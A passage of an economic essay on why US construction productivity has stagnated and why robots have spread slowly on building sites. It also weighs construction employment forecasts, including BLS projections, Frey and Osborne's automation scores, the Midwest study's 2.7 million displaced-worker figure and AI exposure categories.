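Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that value added per US construction worker (sales minus purchased materials and services, adjusted for price changes) was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. It had grown faster than in the rest of the economy during the 1950s and much of the 1960s. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Other countries have a milder version of the problem. Across 29 countries, construction productivity grew an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies.

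A 40% fall is so large that economists have long suspected the statistics. Goolsbee and Syverson point out that a measurement error could explain the decline only if the error started growing around 1970, when the decline began. They found no such change in the counts of workers, but found one in the price index that statisticians use to remove inflation from construction output. Until 1969, the index rose at the same rate as prices in general. From 1970, it rose by 5.47% a year, compared with 3.37% for the economy. Over 50 years, that gap reduces the amount of building measured for the same spending by a factor of 2.7. If general inflation is used instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as the economy's.

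The index could still be right, because construction prices may really have risen that fast. Materials prices rose roughly in line with general inflation, and pay and profit margins explain only a small part of the difference. So either builders needed more labour and materials for the same building, or buildings improved in ways the index missed.

Goolsbee and Syverson counted houses to avoid using price indexes. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes also got bigger, and floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the economy's rate of productivity growth.

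These counts leave out most of the people who build a house. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, gives a modern estimate of 86.5 hours of labour per 100 square feet. At that rate, an average new house of 2,480 square feet takes about 2,150 hours, so one employee could not build even one a year. Subcontractors' workers do much of the rest. Potter compares the modern estimate with a government study which found that 100 square feet took 85 hours in 1962. The number has hardly changed in 60 years, although a modern house has more bathrooms, better insulation and more steel ties against wind and earthquakes.

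Subcontracting also explains why some official figures look much better. *BLS Study Touts Construction Productivity*, an article from IIBEC, a trade body for building consultants, reports that labour productivity rose by 1.1% a year in single-family building and by 3.7% in blocks of flats from 1987 to 2016. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) says that the bureau's measures exclude subcontractors' hours, and that including them usually lowers the growth, often by a lot. If a builder replaces half its employees with a subcontractor and completes the same number of houses, its measured productivity doubles.

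The official productivity figures also vary too much to show the effect of new machines. Productivity in industrial building rose by 45.7% in 2023 and another 16.0% in 2024, while in blocks of flats it fell by 12.8% in 2024. Robots did not cause these changes, which occurred because output rose or fell sharply while the builders' own hours hardly changed.

Later work mostly supports Goolsbee and Syverson but finds a smaller decline. Garcia and Molloy (2023) concluded in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* that unrecorded improvements in quality could not explain the weak growth, even on generous assumptions. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated* estimates that correcting measurement problems would change average productivity growth between 1990 and 2024 from −1.0% to −0.3% a year. It is therefore well established that productivity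 has stagnated for a long time, but not that it fell by 40%.

### How land-use rules could keep builders small

Potter blames the stagnation largely on the nature of building. Sites differ in slope, soil and climate, and the United States has around 20,000 authorities that issue permits, each with its own requirements. These differences make it hard to repeat one operation thousands of times.

Construction sites differed just as much in the 1950s, yet the number of homes built per worker was rising. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extends the count of homes per construction worker back to 1900. It was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then dropped. During the rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars per car worker. The largest builders of the period put up thousands of houses on each site of more than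 5,000 acres, and those sites would have been very well suited to a robot that does only one task.

D'Amico and colleagues argue that strict local land-use rules discourage large housing projects. In their model, a developer chooses how many homes to propose, and a bigger proposal is less likely to win approval. Projects of up to *m* homes always pass. A larger project of *b* homes passes with probability (*m*/*b*)^*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how strict the rules are. Suppose *m* is 10. With *ρ* at 0.5, a proposal for 40 homes has a 50% chance and yields 20 homes on average, while one for 1,000 has a 10% chance and yields 100. With *ρ* at 0.9, the averages fall to about 11 and 16, so the larger project is hardly worth proposing.

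Small projects then lead to small firms, because a manager can oversee two sites of 100 houses more easily than 100 sites of two. A small firm has fewer houses over which to spread the cost of new technology, so it buys and develops less. In the model, these rules differ from ordinary barriers to entry, such as an expensive licence, which reduce the number of firms but leave the survivors larger and with more reason to invest.

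Several facts fit the model. The largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new single-family homes in 1950–51 and 24% in 2018–19. About two fifths of workers in new single-family building work for firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers. Firms with 500 or more employees build over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. Construction's share of American patents fell from 8.5% in 1909 to 2.5% in 2020.

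D'Amico and colleagues' best-known estimate is that homebuilders would produce about 60% more homes per employee if their firms matched manufacturers in size. This assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. If only a tenth is, the gain is 12%. The study does not establish which share is closer to the truth, because efficient firms also tend to grow. Large builders may also subcontract more, which would inflate their output per employee, but subtracting payments to subcontractors hardly weakened the link between a firm's size and its revenue per employee.

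The direct evidence on regulation shows a much smaller effect. Moving from a city with rules like Atlanta's to one with rules like San Francisco's is associated with 5.4% less revenue per construction employee and 5% less capital. A 40% decline would take about nine such steps. D'Amico and colleagues could reply that comparing cities misses the largest loss, because if regulation prevents a machine from being invented, every city goes without it. Garcia and Molloy's results support them on permit delays, since productivity fell most in places where permits took a long time. Goldman Sachs estimates that regulation has reduced annual growth by 0.7 percentage points since the 1960s, nearly as much as the 0.8 points it credits to new technology.

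Land-use rules are probably one cause, but they cannot be the only one. The median project was a single house even in 1950. Much work would also stay small under any rules, because renovation accounts for 37% of residential construction spending by D'Amico and colleagues' figures, and nearly half by Potter's.

### When another firm gets the saving

A robot can save a construction project money overall while losing money for the firm that hires it. Suppose a drywall subcontractor pays $5,000 to have a robot print the floor plan. It saves $3,000 of its own labour, while the electrician and the plumber each save $1,500 because they no longer have to measure. The project gains $1,000, but the drywall firm loses $2,000, so it has no reason to hire the robot.

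The general contractor could pay for the printing instead and ask all three firms for lower bids. That works only if the firms trust the printed lines enough to lower their prices before seeing them. If they bid as usual, they keep the $6,000 and the general contractor loses $5,000. Schindler avoids this problem because it uses its own lift-shaft robot.

Whoever tries a new method also bears its risk. According to Potter, subcontractors often work from sparse drawings and fill the gaps with shared habits. A new method disrupts these habits, so it needs more design work and training, and a misunderstanding can be expensive. Donnelly, summarising an earlier essay by Potter in *Construction is right-skewed and fat tailed*, explains that costs are also much more likely to go over budget than under it. A method that saves $20,000 on nine jobs out of ten and causes a $250,000 overrun on the tenth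 loses an average of $7,000 a job. An experienced contractor will suspect this, though one who has seen only the nine good jobs might not know it.

### Why slumps favour hired labour

American builders started about 2.1 million homes in 2005 and 550,000 in 2009. A contractor without machines could respond to the drop by hiring fewer subcontractors. One that had borrowed to buy the $300,000 robot from the earlier example would still have owed about $90,000 a year. It would also have struggled to sell the robot, since other potential buyers were also short of work.

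The modular factories that failed had the same problem on a larger scale. Small contractors can limit it by renting machines, but a rental company also needs steady demand, and a national slump hits all its customers at once.

### Building codes, insurance and safety rules

Building codes mostly govern the finished building, so an inspector has no reason to treat a hole of the right size in the right place differently because a robot drilled it. Walls made of printed concrete or glued blocks are harder to get approved, because many codes prescribe the materials and methods a builder may use. The maker then has to pay a laboratory for tests or persuade each local authority to accept an alternative.

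Building codes take years to change. Potter reports that model codes typically come out every three or five years, and that the rules for tall timber buildings took more than a decade to get into them. States then adopt the new version at their own pace, and some still use editions from 2012 and 2015. This helps explain why 3D-printed houses spread slowly, but it explains little about why a contractor doesn't rent a ceiling-drilling robot.

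Insurance affects both kinds of machine. If a robot drills through a hidden cable, the fault may lie with the operator, the robot's maker, or whoever left the cable out of the building model. A contractor can rarely agree liability with all of them beforehand. Insurers also set prices from past claims, which a new machine doesn't have. High injury costs could still favour robots. Potter cites New York, where liability law makes builders more expensive to insure. Once an insurer has enough evidence to lower the premium, a machine that takes people off ladders should be worth more there than in a state with cheap insurance.

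Safety rules for robots were developed for factory cells, where a fence keeps people out. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots on construction sites, so employers have to apply their general duty to keep workers safe and decide for themselves what is enough. The European Union's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines and requires that a supervisor be able to monitor them remotely. Clear rules like these add costs, but with them a cautious contractor knows what it has to do.

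### What unions and masons object to

Unions have sometimes blocked labour-saving methods. According to Potter, the American lift installers' union resists prefabrication, and plumbers' unions have lobbied against flexible plastic pipe, which is easier than copper for non-plumbers to install. In a Philadelphia dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1967, carpenters refused to hang doors that a factory had cut to fit. Their agreement with the contractor allowed them to refuse, and the Court upheld it as a lawful way of protecting their work.

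A union agreement can also make it unclear who should run a robot. A layout robot marks walls for carpenters and pipe positions for plumbers, and either trade may claim the job. If both trades send someone to run it, the robot saves little labour.

Still, only about one in ten American construction workers belongs to a union, and homebuilding is mostly non-union. If unions were the main obstacle, robots would be common on non-union sites, and they aren't.

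Workers' reactions depend on which part of the job a machine takes over. Some masons see SAM, the bricklaying robot, as a competitor for the skilled part of their job, while others are glad to be spared the lifting. MULE, a lifting aid, leaves the skilled part to masons. It threatens few of their jobs and may let older masons work longer, which probably helps explain why it has sold better than SAM.

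### Japan's first construction robots

Japan in the 1980s offered makers of construction robots better conditions than the United States. Its largest contractors designed and constructed buildings, ran their own research institutes and kept long relationships with their subcontractors. They also had plenty of orders and too few workers.

In 1983 the Japanese contractor Shimizu put a robot to work spraying fireproofing on steel beams. Over the next decade or so, Japanese firms developed well over a hundred types of construction robot, including machines that smoothed concrete, welded columns and fitted ceiling boards. The floor-smoothing machines were among the more successful because a fresh slab is flat, open and empty. Many of the others needed so much preparation and attention that they saved little labour.

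The contractors then tried to reproduce factory conditions on the building site. Shimizu's SMART system, first used on a 20-storey bank building in Nagoya in the early 1990s, put a temporary roof over the unfinished structure so that work could continue in the rain. Computer-guided hoists under the roof carried steel columns, beams and floor panels into place, and robots welded the joints. When a storey was complete, jacks raised the whole roof by one floor and the process began again. Shimizu reported labour savings of around 30%, and rivals such as Obayashi and Kajima built similar systems.

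These systems worked, but they were worthwhile only on tall, regular buildings. If a crew needs 36 working days to put up and take down the temporary roof, and the system saves two days a storey, it takes 18 storeys to recover that time. Contractors used such systems on a few dozen buildings at most.

Japan's property bubble then burst, and construction investment fell by half, from about ¥84 trillion in 1992 to ¥42 trillion in 2010. Workers became easy to find and clients wanted low prices, so the contractors dropped most of their robots. Each contractor had also developed its own machines and was usually their only customer, so no model sold in large enough numbers to become cheap.

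The shortage has since returned, and this time it looks likely to last longer. Japan had about 6.9 million construction workers in 1997 and has fewer than 5 million today, of whom more than a third are 55 or older. The law has limited their overtime since April 2024. The government wants to cut the labour needed on public works sites by 30% by 2040. Contractors that once developed competing robots now develop and share them through a consortium, which should give each successful machine many more users.

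Japan's experience suggests that fixing the industry's organisation would not be enough. Japanese contractors had the size, research budgets and control over projects that American firms lack, yet they still gave up on the machines when labour became cheap. A labour shortage that lasts only a few years does not justify a machine that takes a decade to develop.

### Do 55% of construction firms use robots?

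By 2024 even the best-known rebar-tying robot had worked on only dozens of American projects. Yet in 2021 ABB, the Swiss company that makes industrial robots, reported that 55% of construction companies use robots, based on a survey of 1,900 construction businesses in Europe, the United States and China. At that rate, more than half a million construction establishments in the United States would be using them.

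The figure depends on what counts as a robot and what counts as using one. Many contractors own a motorised total station, which manufacturers call "robotic", and a drone or a welding arm in a steel workshop might count too. The survey also counted firms, not how much work robots do. If 100 firms each have 50 jobs a year and 55 of them try a robot on one job, 55% of firms use robots but robots appear on only 1.1% of jobs.

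Surveys with stricter questions give much lower figures. The US Census Bureau asked about reprogrammable, automatically controlled machines, and about 2% of firms across all industries had used them between 2016 and 2018. In another government survey, cited by D'Amico and colleagues, 15.4% of construction firms said they had innovated in any of their business processes between 2017 and 2019, compared with 22.6% of other firms. Robot use has surely grown since then, but 55% still seems too high a figure for robots doing building work on site.

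### Is labour scarce enough to change this?

A shortage of workers is the strongest pressure on builders to adopt machines, though economists disagree about how serious it is. Many contractors in the 2026 survey mentioned earlier blamed the shortage for delays. Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update 2 2 26*, doubts that there is a general shortage. Between January and October 2025, the volume of construction fell by 4% while the number of jobs rose by 0.5%. If firms had been short of workers, less work should have eased the shortage.

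Contractors may instead have kept workers they didn't need at the time, for fear of not finding them again. Zarenski forecast another fall in volume of 3.7% in 2026, which could eliminate around 300,000 jobs. But the industry had 8,328,000 employees in January, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026), and still had about the same number in June.

In the year to January 2026, residential construction lost 43,600 jobs while the rest of the industry gained almost 88,000, a difference that the total doesn't show. A contractor in one city can badly need electricians while framers in another are looking for work.

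Much of the growth comes from data centres. According to a headline in Construction Executive, spending on them has grown at an annualised 149% since March 2026, a pace that would raise spending by 58% in six months. Data centres suit robots better than houses do because their large halls have thousands of similar ceiling fixings and a late opening costs their owners a lot. But in 2025 they made up only about 2% of American construction spending, so they are more likely to give robot makers a first market than to change the whole industry.

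Retirement puts less pressure on American builders than on Japanese ones. The median American construction worker is about 42, close to the median for all workers. Immigration limits could matter more than retirement, since about a quarter of construction workers were born abroad. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors, 28% of firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months.

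Wages have not risen enough to change most firms' choices. Goolsbee and Syverson found that pay per worker in construction grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the economy as a whole between 1950 and 2020, a total of about 10%. Construction pay was again growing faster than private-sector pay in early 2026. But even if wages outpaced machine prices by one percentage point a year for ten years, the $300,000 robot would still have to work 36% of its available hours to break even, compared with 40% now. A firm that can keep a robot busy for only 15% of the year would still lose money on it.

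A contractor who cannot find a crew at any reasonable wage has a much stronger reason to try a machine, but the trades hurt most by immigration limits are poorly equipped to use one. More than half of American drywall installers are immigrants, and they tend to work for small subcontractors that cannot afford a robot and do not have enough large jobs to keep one in use.

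## What have forecasts of construction employment assumed?

Forecasts of American construction employment range from steady growth to the loss of half the jobs in the main trades. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions, because few sites have used robots long enough to show what happens to jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the construction trades to have 6% more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, assuming that technology will keep changing work about as fast as it has in the past. In 2018 the Midwest Economic Policy Institute, a research group that studies construction and infrastructure, calculated with the University of Illinois that automation could displace 2.7 million construction workers by 2057. Both groups assumed that machines would take over all the work they were technically able to do.

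### The official projections for 2025–35

The Bureau first projects the labour force and the whole economy, then output and employment in each industry, and finally the number of jobs in each occupation. A trade's projected growth therefore depends mainly on the industries that employ it. The Bureau can also change an occupation's share of an industry's jobs if, for example, it expects new tools to save labour.

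The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, put growth in all American jobs at 3.5% over the decade. Several large construction trades beat that average, but the ones that the Bureau links to new tools or factory-made parts mostly grow slowly or shrink:

| Occupation | Change, 2025–35 | Jobs gained or lost | What the Bureau expects to affect demand |
|---|---|---|---|
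| Electricians | +9% | +75,900 | Data centres and the power grid |
| Construction labourers | +7% | +109,300 | Overall building activity, repairs to infrastructure |
| Carpenters | +4% | +35,000 | New homes, partly offset by prefabricated parts |
| Drywall and ceiling tile installers | +2% | +2,500 | New buildings and remodelling |
| Masonry workers | +1% | +3,300 | Road and building work, partly offset by factory-made panels |
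| Tapers | −2% | −300 | New tools that save time |
| Helpers to masons and tile setters | −12% | −1,700 | Prefabricated parts |

The first row, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, covers all electricians, including those who work in factories. Combined employment of labourers and helpers is projected to grow by 6%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Equipment Operators* gives an older projection, in which equipment operator jobs grow by 4%, from 539,500 in 2024 to 559,000 in 2034. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which sorts newer projections into broad bands, puts operators of excavators and bulldozers in "faster than average", but puts pile driver operators and operators of paving and compacting machines in "decline". A year earlier, the Bureau had expected the last two groups to grow by 3 or 4% over the decade. Cost estimators and workers who place reinforcing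 bars are also in "decline".

The table gives no reasons for the four projected declines, so they may not be a forecast of automation, although machines or software already do some of the work in all four occupations. The Bureau also expects 36.5% more solar panel installers, even though many robots have been developed to do their work. It expects more excavator operators too, in a projection published the same month that excavators with no one in the cab began paid work.

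### How the Bureau allows for new technology

The article on the previous edition, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year, which lets the Bureau ignore booms and slumps. It also assumes that technology will change the structure of the economy at its historical pace, which has usually been slower than technologists expected. The Bureau acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change. In the newer release, it says it adjusts conservatively for emerging technologies, for instance when there is convincing evidence of long-term structural change.

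The projection for tapers suggests how small such an adjustment can be. Tapers and drywall installers work mostly for the same kind of firm, so without new tools their numbers would probably grow at about the same rate. If tapers matched the installers' 2.4%, there would be about 16,200 in 2035. The Bureau expects 15,500, so the new tools seem to lower the projection by roughly 700 jobs, or 4% over ten years.

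That forecast implies little use of robots. In the earlier drywall example, a robot took over about four of the five hours the crew spent directly on finishing joints. If most contractors used such a machine by 2035, the number of tapers would fall by much more than 4%, unless there was also much more drywall to finish.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Masonry Workers* attributes labour savings to factory-made panels and does not mention bricklaying robots. Because panels move some of the work into a factory, employment of masons could fall more than the total labour needed to build a wall does.

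### How accurate were earlier projections?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projection of construction employment in 2024 was 1.3 million jobs too low. The Bureau projected 6.93 million employees, but the industry had 8.21 million, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. Chmura's *Highlights from the New Industry Employment Projections* puts the projected growth at 1.2% a year, which implies about 780,000 new jobs over the decade. The industry added about 2.1 million, growing by 2.9% a year. Two years before that projection, the Bureau had projected growth of 2.6% a year for 2012–22, so its revision made the forecast less accurate.

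The error for construction, 15.6%, is more than twice the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects in the trades. It came mostly from demand. The Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* attributes the low forecasts across the economy to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic, which the Bureau's method can't anticipate because it ignores the business cycle. The Bureau was better at predicting the direction of change, and correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of the major occupational groups.

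The Bureau also forecast construction and extraction workers' share of all jobs to within 0.03 percentage points. This was probably partly luck. The group includes miners and oil workers, and the Bureau had expected 924,000 mining jobs in 2024, but there were 586,000. Its overestimate of miners would have offset its underestimate of builders.

Single trades are harder to forecast. The magazine Electrical Contractor reported that there were 666,900 electricians in 2016 and that the Bureau expected 726,500 by 2026, but there were already 821,000 by 2025. *Job Outlook for Masonry Workers*, a careers page that repeats the Bureau's figures, shows 292,500 masons in 2016 and expected growth of 12% by 2026, but by 2025 the number had fallen 5% to 277,700. Changes in how the Bureau classifies and counts occupations may explain some of the fall, but bricklaying robots explain hardly any of it because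 American builders bought so few.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found a similar pattern across the economy. The Bureau often got the direction of change right, but the mix of jobs changed two to three times as much as projected. New technology caused some of the worst errors. For instance, the number of data scientists grew by 553%, when the Bureau had projected 23%. If the projection for tapers follows this pattern, their number could fall by much more than 2%.

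The forecasts also change between editions. ENR's *Labor Dept. Projects 10-Year Gain for Construction Employment* (2024) reports that the Bureau raised its forecast of construction growth from 0.1% a year in one edition to 0.5% in the next. An economist at Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, told ENR that forecasts over such a long period deserve little weight. The direction and the ranking of the trades are more useful than the percentages, and the Bureau gives similar advice.

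### Estimates of what machines could do

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University started from what machines could do instead of past trends. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of a job, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. They used the model to estimate the probability that computers could automate each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two.

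Frey and Osborne's paper became famous for its figure of 47% of American jobs at risk, a warning that the Roosevelt Institute's *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) repeats. The figure was the share of jobs in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would buy the machines, so it was not a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

In 2017, McKinsey divided occupations into activities and estimated how much of each activity existing technology could do. For construction, it put the potential at 70% for predictable physical work and 38% for unpredictable physical work, according to Tank Transport's *Robots Will Disrupt Construction Industry* (2018). A worker who split the day evenly between the two would have an automation potential of 54%. The distinction makes sense for building sites, but the estimate depends on how each activity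 is classified. Excavation, for example, can look predictable even though the digger may hit a boulder.

McKinsey's estimates of what machines could do are easy to confuse with its forecast of what employers will do. It estimated that machines could do about half of all work activities worldwide but could completely take over only 5% of occupations. The forecast, which the Roosevelt Institute attributes to a 2017 McKinsey report, is that a third of American workers would be displaced from their current jobs.

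### Rebuilding the 2.7 million

The Midwest study took the number of workers in ten trades from the Bureau and assumed that each trade would grow by 6.5% a decade until 2057. Over four decades, that growth multiplies employment by 1.065⁴, or about 1.29. The study then multiplied the projected employment in each trade by McKinsey's automation potential for that trade.

Construction Dive published the number of displaced workers for two trades, which makes it possible to work backwards to the starting figures:

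| Trade | Displaced by 2057 | Automation potential | Implied jobs in 2057 without automation | Implied jobs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment operators | 404,000 | 88% | 459,000 | 357,000 |
| Carpenters | 435,000 | 50% | 870,000 | 676,000 |
| All ten trades | 2.7 million | 49% | 5.5 million | 4.3 million |

The study used an automation potential of 42% for electricians. There were 666,900 electricians in 2016, and the same method projects about 858,000 by 2057, of whom automation would displace 360,000.

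Growth has little effect on the result. The method would still give 2.1 million displaced workers with no growth, and 3.4 million with growth of 13% a decade. The assumption that matters most does not appear as a number in the calculation. It is that contractors will adopt machines for 100% of the work machines can technically do. If they adopted them for half of that work, the total would be 1.35 million, and for a tenth, it would be 270,000.

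The choice of 2057 also has almost no effect on the result. The method assumes the same automation potential for any year, so applying it to 2037 gives a figure of 2.4 million displaced workers. The calculation doesn't account for how fast machines improve, fall in price or spread from one contractor to the next. It also leaves out the obstacles that have slowed construction robots so far, such as small jobs, idle machines and savings that go to another firm.

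The 2.7 million "displaced" jobs are counted against the 5.5 million that the trades would otherwise have had in 2057, rather than against the number at the start. Subtracting them leaves 2.8 million jobs, which is 1.5 million, or about a third, fewer than at the start.

The researchers acknowledged much of this. The abstract of the Labor Education Program's *The Potential Economic Consequences of a Highly Automated Construction Industry* describes the study as a "theoretical assessment" of what would happen if construction followed manufacturing. ForConstructionPros' *STUDY* describes it as a thought experiment. Frank Manzo, one of the researchers, told Construction Dive that people would still be needed unless machines could do 100% of a task, and that there would be no huge effects within five years. Headlines reported the 2.7 million figure without these qualifications.

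Press reports also give different figures for how much workers could lose. ENR's *Trainers Sharpen Worker Skills for Automation* says labour income could fall by $127.5 billion, while ForConstructionPros gives an annual loss of $41 billion. The larger figure is probably everything the displaced workers earned, and the smaller one is what they would lose if they all found other work at lower pay. Workers who moved from construction to other jobs between 2010 and 2017 took an average pay cut of 32%, and 32% of $127.5 billion is about $41 billion.

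### What happened to the trades with high scores

Frey and Osborne gave equipment operators a probability of 95%, cement masons 94%, bricklayers 82% and electricians 15%. More than 12 years later, employment has not followed those scores:

| Trade | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment operators | 95% | Up by about a third, 2017 to 2024 |
| Masonry workers | 94% for cement masons, 82% for bricklayers | Down 5%, 2016 to 2025 |
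| Electricians | 15% | Up 23%, 2016 to 2025 |

There were already more equipment operators in 2024 than the Midwest study expected in 2057, even before it subtracted any for automation. The Bureau counted 489,300 in 2024, excluding operators of paving and pile-driving machines, while the study's implied figure for 2057 is 357,000. The study's figure probably leaves out the self-employed, but few operators work for themselves. The Bureau also projects 896,900 electricians in 2035, more than the 858,000 that the study's growth rate implies for 2057.

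The scores could still be right, because a machine may be able to do a job long before anyone buys one, and jobs can increase because there is more to build. Frey and Osborne's high score for operators looks more plausible now than it did in 2020, because some excavators now dig without a driver. But the scores did not predict which trades would lose jobs in the following decade, and anyone who avoided training as an operator because of the 95% score would have missed a period of strong hiring.

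### AI exposure scores

Alongside its 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, from low to very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the Bureau combined five outside sources to do this.

Three of the five sources are theoretical. One asked people whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities each job requires. The other two had experts and AI models rate whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The remaining two sources use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do, and match those requests to tasks or activities in each occupation.

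The five scores have different scales, so the Bureau replaced each one with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower on the same measure. It estimated the missing ranks, about 5% of the total. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two based on actual use. A trade that outranks 4%, 10% and 20% of occupations on the theoretical measures, and 6% and 12% on the measures of actual use, would have medians of 10% and 9%. A clustering program then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories.

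The Bureau's categories do not account for robots. The theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities as of mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five concern only language models. Chatbot records don't include driverless excavators, so these machines could replace every excavator operator in the country without changing the operators' score. The Bureau warns that a low category does not mean an occupation is safe from future technology. The categories are also relative, so they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

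The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same occupation. Frey and Osborne gave bricklayers an 82% probability of automation, but on one of the language-model measures bricklayers score only 0.0385 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for the median occupation, according to CareerFitter's *Masonry Worker*. A job with 13 tasks would score 0.0385 if one task counted at half weight and the rest not at all. Both scores can be reasonable, because a robot could lay bricks even though a language model can't.

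Exposure scores are more informative about construction's office jobs. Software can already draft a list of materials from drawings, and the Bureau expects fewer cost estimators in 2035. But even for office jobs, a high score does not show whether a contractor will employ fewer estimators or ask the same ones to prepare more bids.

### How many workers do builders "need"?

Trade associations publish a different kind of forecast, the number of workers that the industry must find. The published figures differ widely:

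| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Builders and Contractors | 349,000 in 2026, 456,000 in 2027 | Net new workers needed |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 587,000 a year | Openings in construction and extraction occupations |
| National Association of Home Builders | 723,000 a year | Hires that construction requires |

The first row comes from *The State of the U.S. Construction Workforce* (2026), a summary by the staffing firm Amtec. The last row comes from the Home Builders Institute's *Construction Labor Market Report* (2025) and is based on the Bureau's data and projections, so it is not independent evidence of a shortage.

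Most forecast openings come from replacing people who retire or change occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 62,800 openings a year for carpenters, only 3,500 of them from growth. Even tapers, whose numbers are expected to fall, will have about 900 openings a year. Because of this turnover, if a robot reduced the need for carpenters by 3% a year, contractors could hire about 27,000 fewer newcomers each year and lay nobody off. The people affected would be those who never got an apprenticeship, and no count of displaced workers would include them.

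Associated Builders and Contractors bases its figure on the past relationship between construction spending and employment. In recent editions, it has assumed that each extra billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending requires roughly 3,500 more workers. In effect, it assumes that output per worker on the new projects will be about the same as in the past. Given the industry's record, that is a reasonable guess for one or two years, but it leaves out any large gain from automation.

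The result is very sensitive to that guess because the workforce is so large. With 8.33 million employees, a 1% rise in output per worker would let contractors do the same work with about 82,000 fewer people, nearly a quarter of the 349,000 the association says the industry needs. A rise of a little over 4% would offset the full 349,000.

Some firms can shrink even when the country as a whole needs more construction workers. In a 2026 AGC survey, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% over the past year, while 34% had increased it by at least that much.

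The Home Builders Institute also reports that the shortage costs $10.8 billion a year, of which $8.1 billion is the value of 19,000 homes that builders did not build. That is about $426,000 per home, almost the whole cost of constructing a home in Lynch's survey. The timber and labour those homes would have needed could have been used elsewhere, so the loss to the economy is probably much smaller than $8.1 billion.

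### Why jobs depend on demand as well as productivity

The number of jobs in a trade equals the amount of work divided by output per worker. Automation changes output per worker, but the amount of work depends largely on interest rates, population and what people want to build.

The drywall trade gives a simple example. It had 118,000 installers and tapers in 2025. In the earlier example, a robot reduced a crew's labour from 32 hours to 29. Suppose that by 2035 every drywall crew has one, and that nothing else about the work changes:

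| Change in the amount of drywall work | Jobs without robots | Jobs with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 94,400 | 85,600 |
| No change | 118,000 | 106,900 |
| 10% more | 129,800 | 117,600 |
| 20% more | 141,600 | 128,300 |

The robot removes 9% of the jobs in every row. If the amount of work grows by 10%, the trade has 117,600 jobs, almost the same as in 2025, and someone who looked only at employment would conclude that the robots had made no difference. If work falls by 20%, people may blame the robots for all 32,400 lost jobs, although the robots caused only 8,800 of those losses.

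Cheaper work can create demand, but savings in a single trade have a tiny effect. The drywall robot would cut the price of a house by at most 0.2%, which would hardly persuade anyone to build. By the earlier estimate, cutting the cost of seven trades by a quarter would do more, lowering the price of a new house by about 8%. If those trades also needed a quarter fewer hours per house, builders would have to sell a third more houses to keep everyone in those trades employed. An 8% price cut is unlikely to raise sales that much, especially where land-use rules limit new projects.

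If robots spread widely, construction employment would probably be lower than it would have been without them, even if the total kept rising. The official forecast is that employment in the trades will grow by 6% over the decade. That growth would disappear if output per worker rose by 6% more than the Bureau has allowed for, only about 0.6% a year, and the amount of building stayed as projected. In a building boom like that of 2014–24, employment would rise despite a productivity gain of that size, so the effect would not be visible in the total.
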